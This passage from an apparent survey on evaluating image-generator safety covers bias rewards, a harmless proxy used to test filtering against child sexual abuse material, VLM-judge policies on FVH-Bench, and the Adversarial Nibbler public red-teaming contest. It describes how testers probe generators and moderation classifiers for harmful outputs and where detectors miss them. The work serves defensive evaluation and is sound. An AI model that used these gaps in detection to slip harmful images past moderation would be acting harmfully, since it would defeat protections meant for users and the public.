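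A reward for this second form would have to score a group of images. The three per prompt that RISE uses would be too few, because even a generator that shows men and women equally often will produce three doctors of the same gender a quarter of the time. With ten images, this happens only 0.2% of the time, but the search needs more than three times as many images. Cao and colleagues' skin-colour measure would make more sense here, because it could show that a generator gives criminals darker skin than doctors.

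For child sexual abuse material, the main obstacle is legal. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied whether removing pictures of children from a generator's training data would prevent it from producing such material. Generating it is illegal where they work, so they tested whether the model could produce a child wearing glasses instead. This also requires the model to combine a child with another concept, but the pictures are harmless.

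The best of more than 20 automated methods found only 94% of the children in the training data. After filtering, the generators still had a 95% chance of producing the substitute picture within 12 prompts, according to human raters, but the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute covers only dressed children with visible faces and that the real harm is more complex. Failure on the easy substitute is a good reason to distrust a defence, but success is much weaker evidence that it works. The legal barrier also affects classifiers, because researchers who can't lawfully make or keep the images can't label a sample of them to measure a classifier's precision directly.

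### How far written policies and human testers help

A judge with a written policy can score harms that no detector covers. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of how to make image generators safer, measured harassment, self-harm and sexual content by asking a vision-language model one question about each. A second model showed a similar overall trend.

The wording of each question determines what the result means. The question about sexual content includes lingerie and erotic posing, which the criteria for RISE don't count as explicit violations. The harassment question asks whether the image shows, suggests or implies harassment, which leaves much to the judge's interpretation. With the same images and the same judge, a narrower question could give a much lower rate.

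*FVH-Bench* shows how much the details of a policy matter. It tests detection on 500 images that people confirmed as harmful, such as false records and diagrams of dangerous procedures, and on 200 harmless images of the same types.

| Method | Harmful images found |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% |
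| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with specific conditions | 90.8% |

The first five are moderation models. The general policy lists ten areas of risk and requires one overall verdict. The specific policy distinguishes five ways an image can help someone do harm, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each one, the judge checks that the relevant content is present, that the harm is substantial and that the image would support it. The judge then looks for context that makes the image harmless. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, switching from the general policy to the specific one raised the share from 49.8% to 80.4%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having the strongest judge.

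Neither policy produced a false positive on the 200 harmless images, which is encouraging, but the test is too small to show that either policy would work as a reward. The result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, if 1% of a search's images were harmful, only 38% of the flags would be correct. The benchmark's developers also wrote the conditions and the categories of harm, so the conditions may work less well on harms the developers didn't think of.

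People can find such harms without a classifier or a policy. Adversarial Nibbler let the public decide what to try, and it collected failures involving bias and hate as well as sex and violence. But it collected eight times as many sexual prompts as hate prompts, which suggests that the detectors alone don't explain the focus on nudity. Contestants may have found sexual failures easier to produce, easier to recognise or more obvious to look for.

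Quaye and colleagues corrected this imbalance by taking the same number of prompts from each category. Their expanded set also mentions 535 places, compared with 58 in the original 1,000 prompts, but it has 28 times as many prompts and would probably mention more places anyway. They then scored the images with Q16 and two detectors for sexual content, which undid much of this broadening.

The contest's results could be more useful at the scoring stage. A tester could turn each new kind of failure that people report into written criteria for a judge, check the judge against human labels, and only then use its scores as the reward. This would have worked for caricatures in the bias category, which NudeNet can't recognise however many prompts a language model writes.
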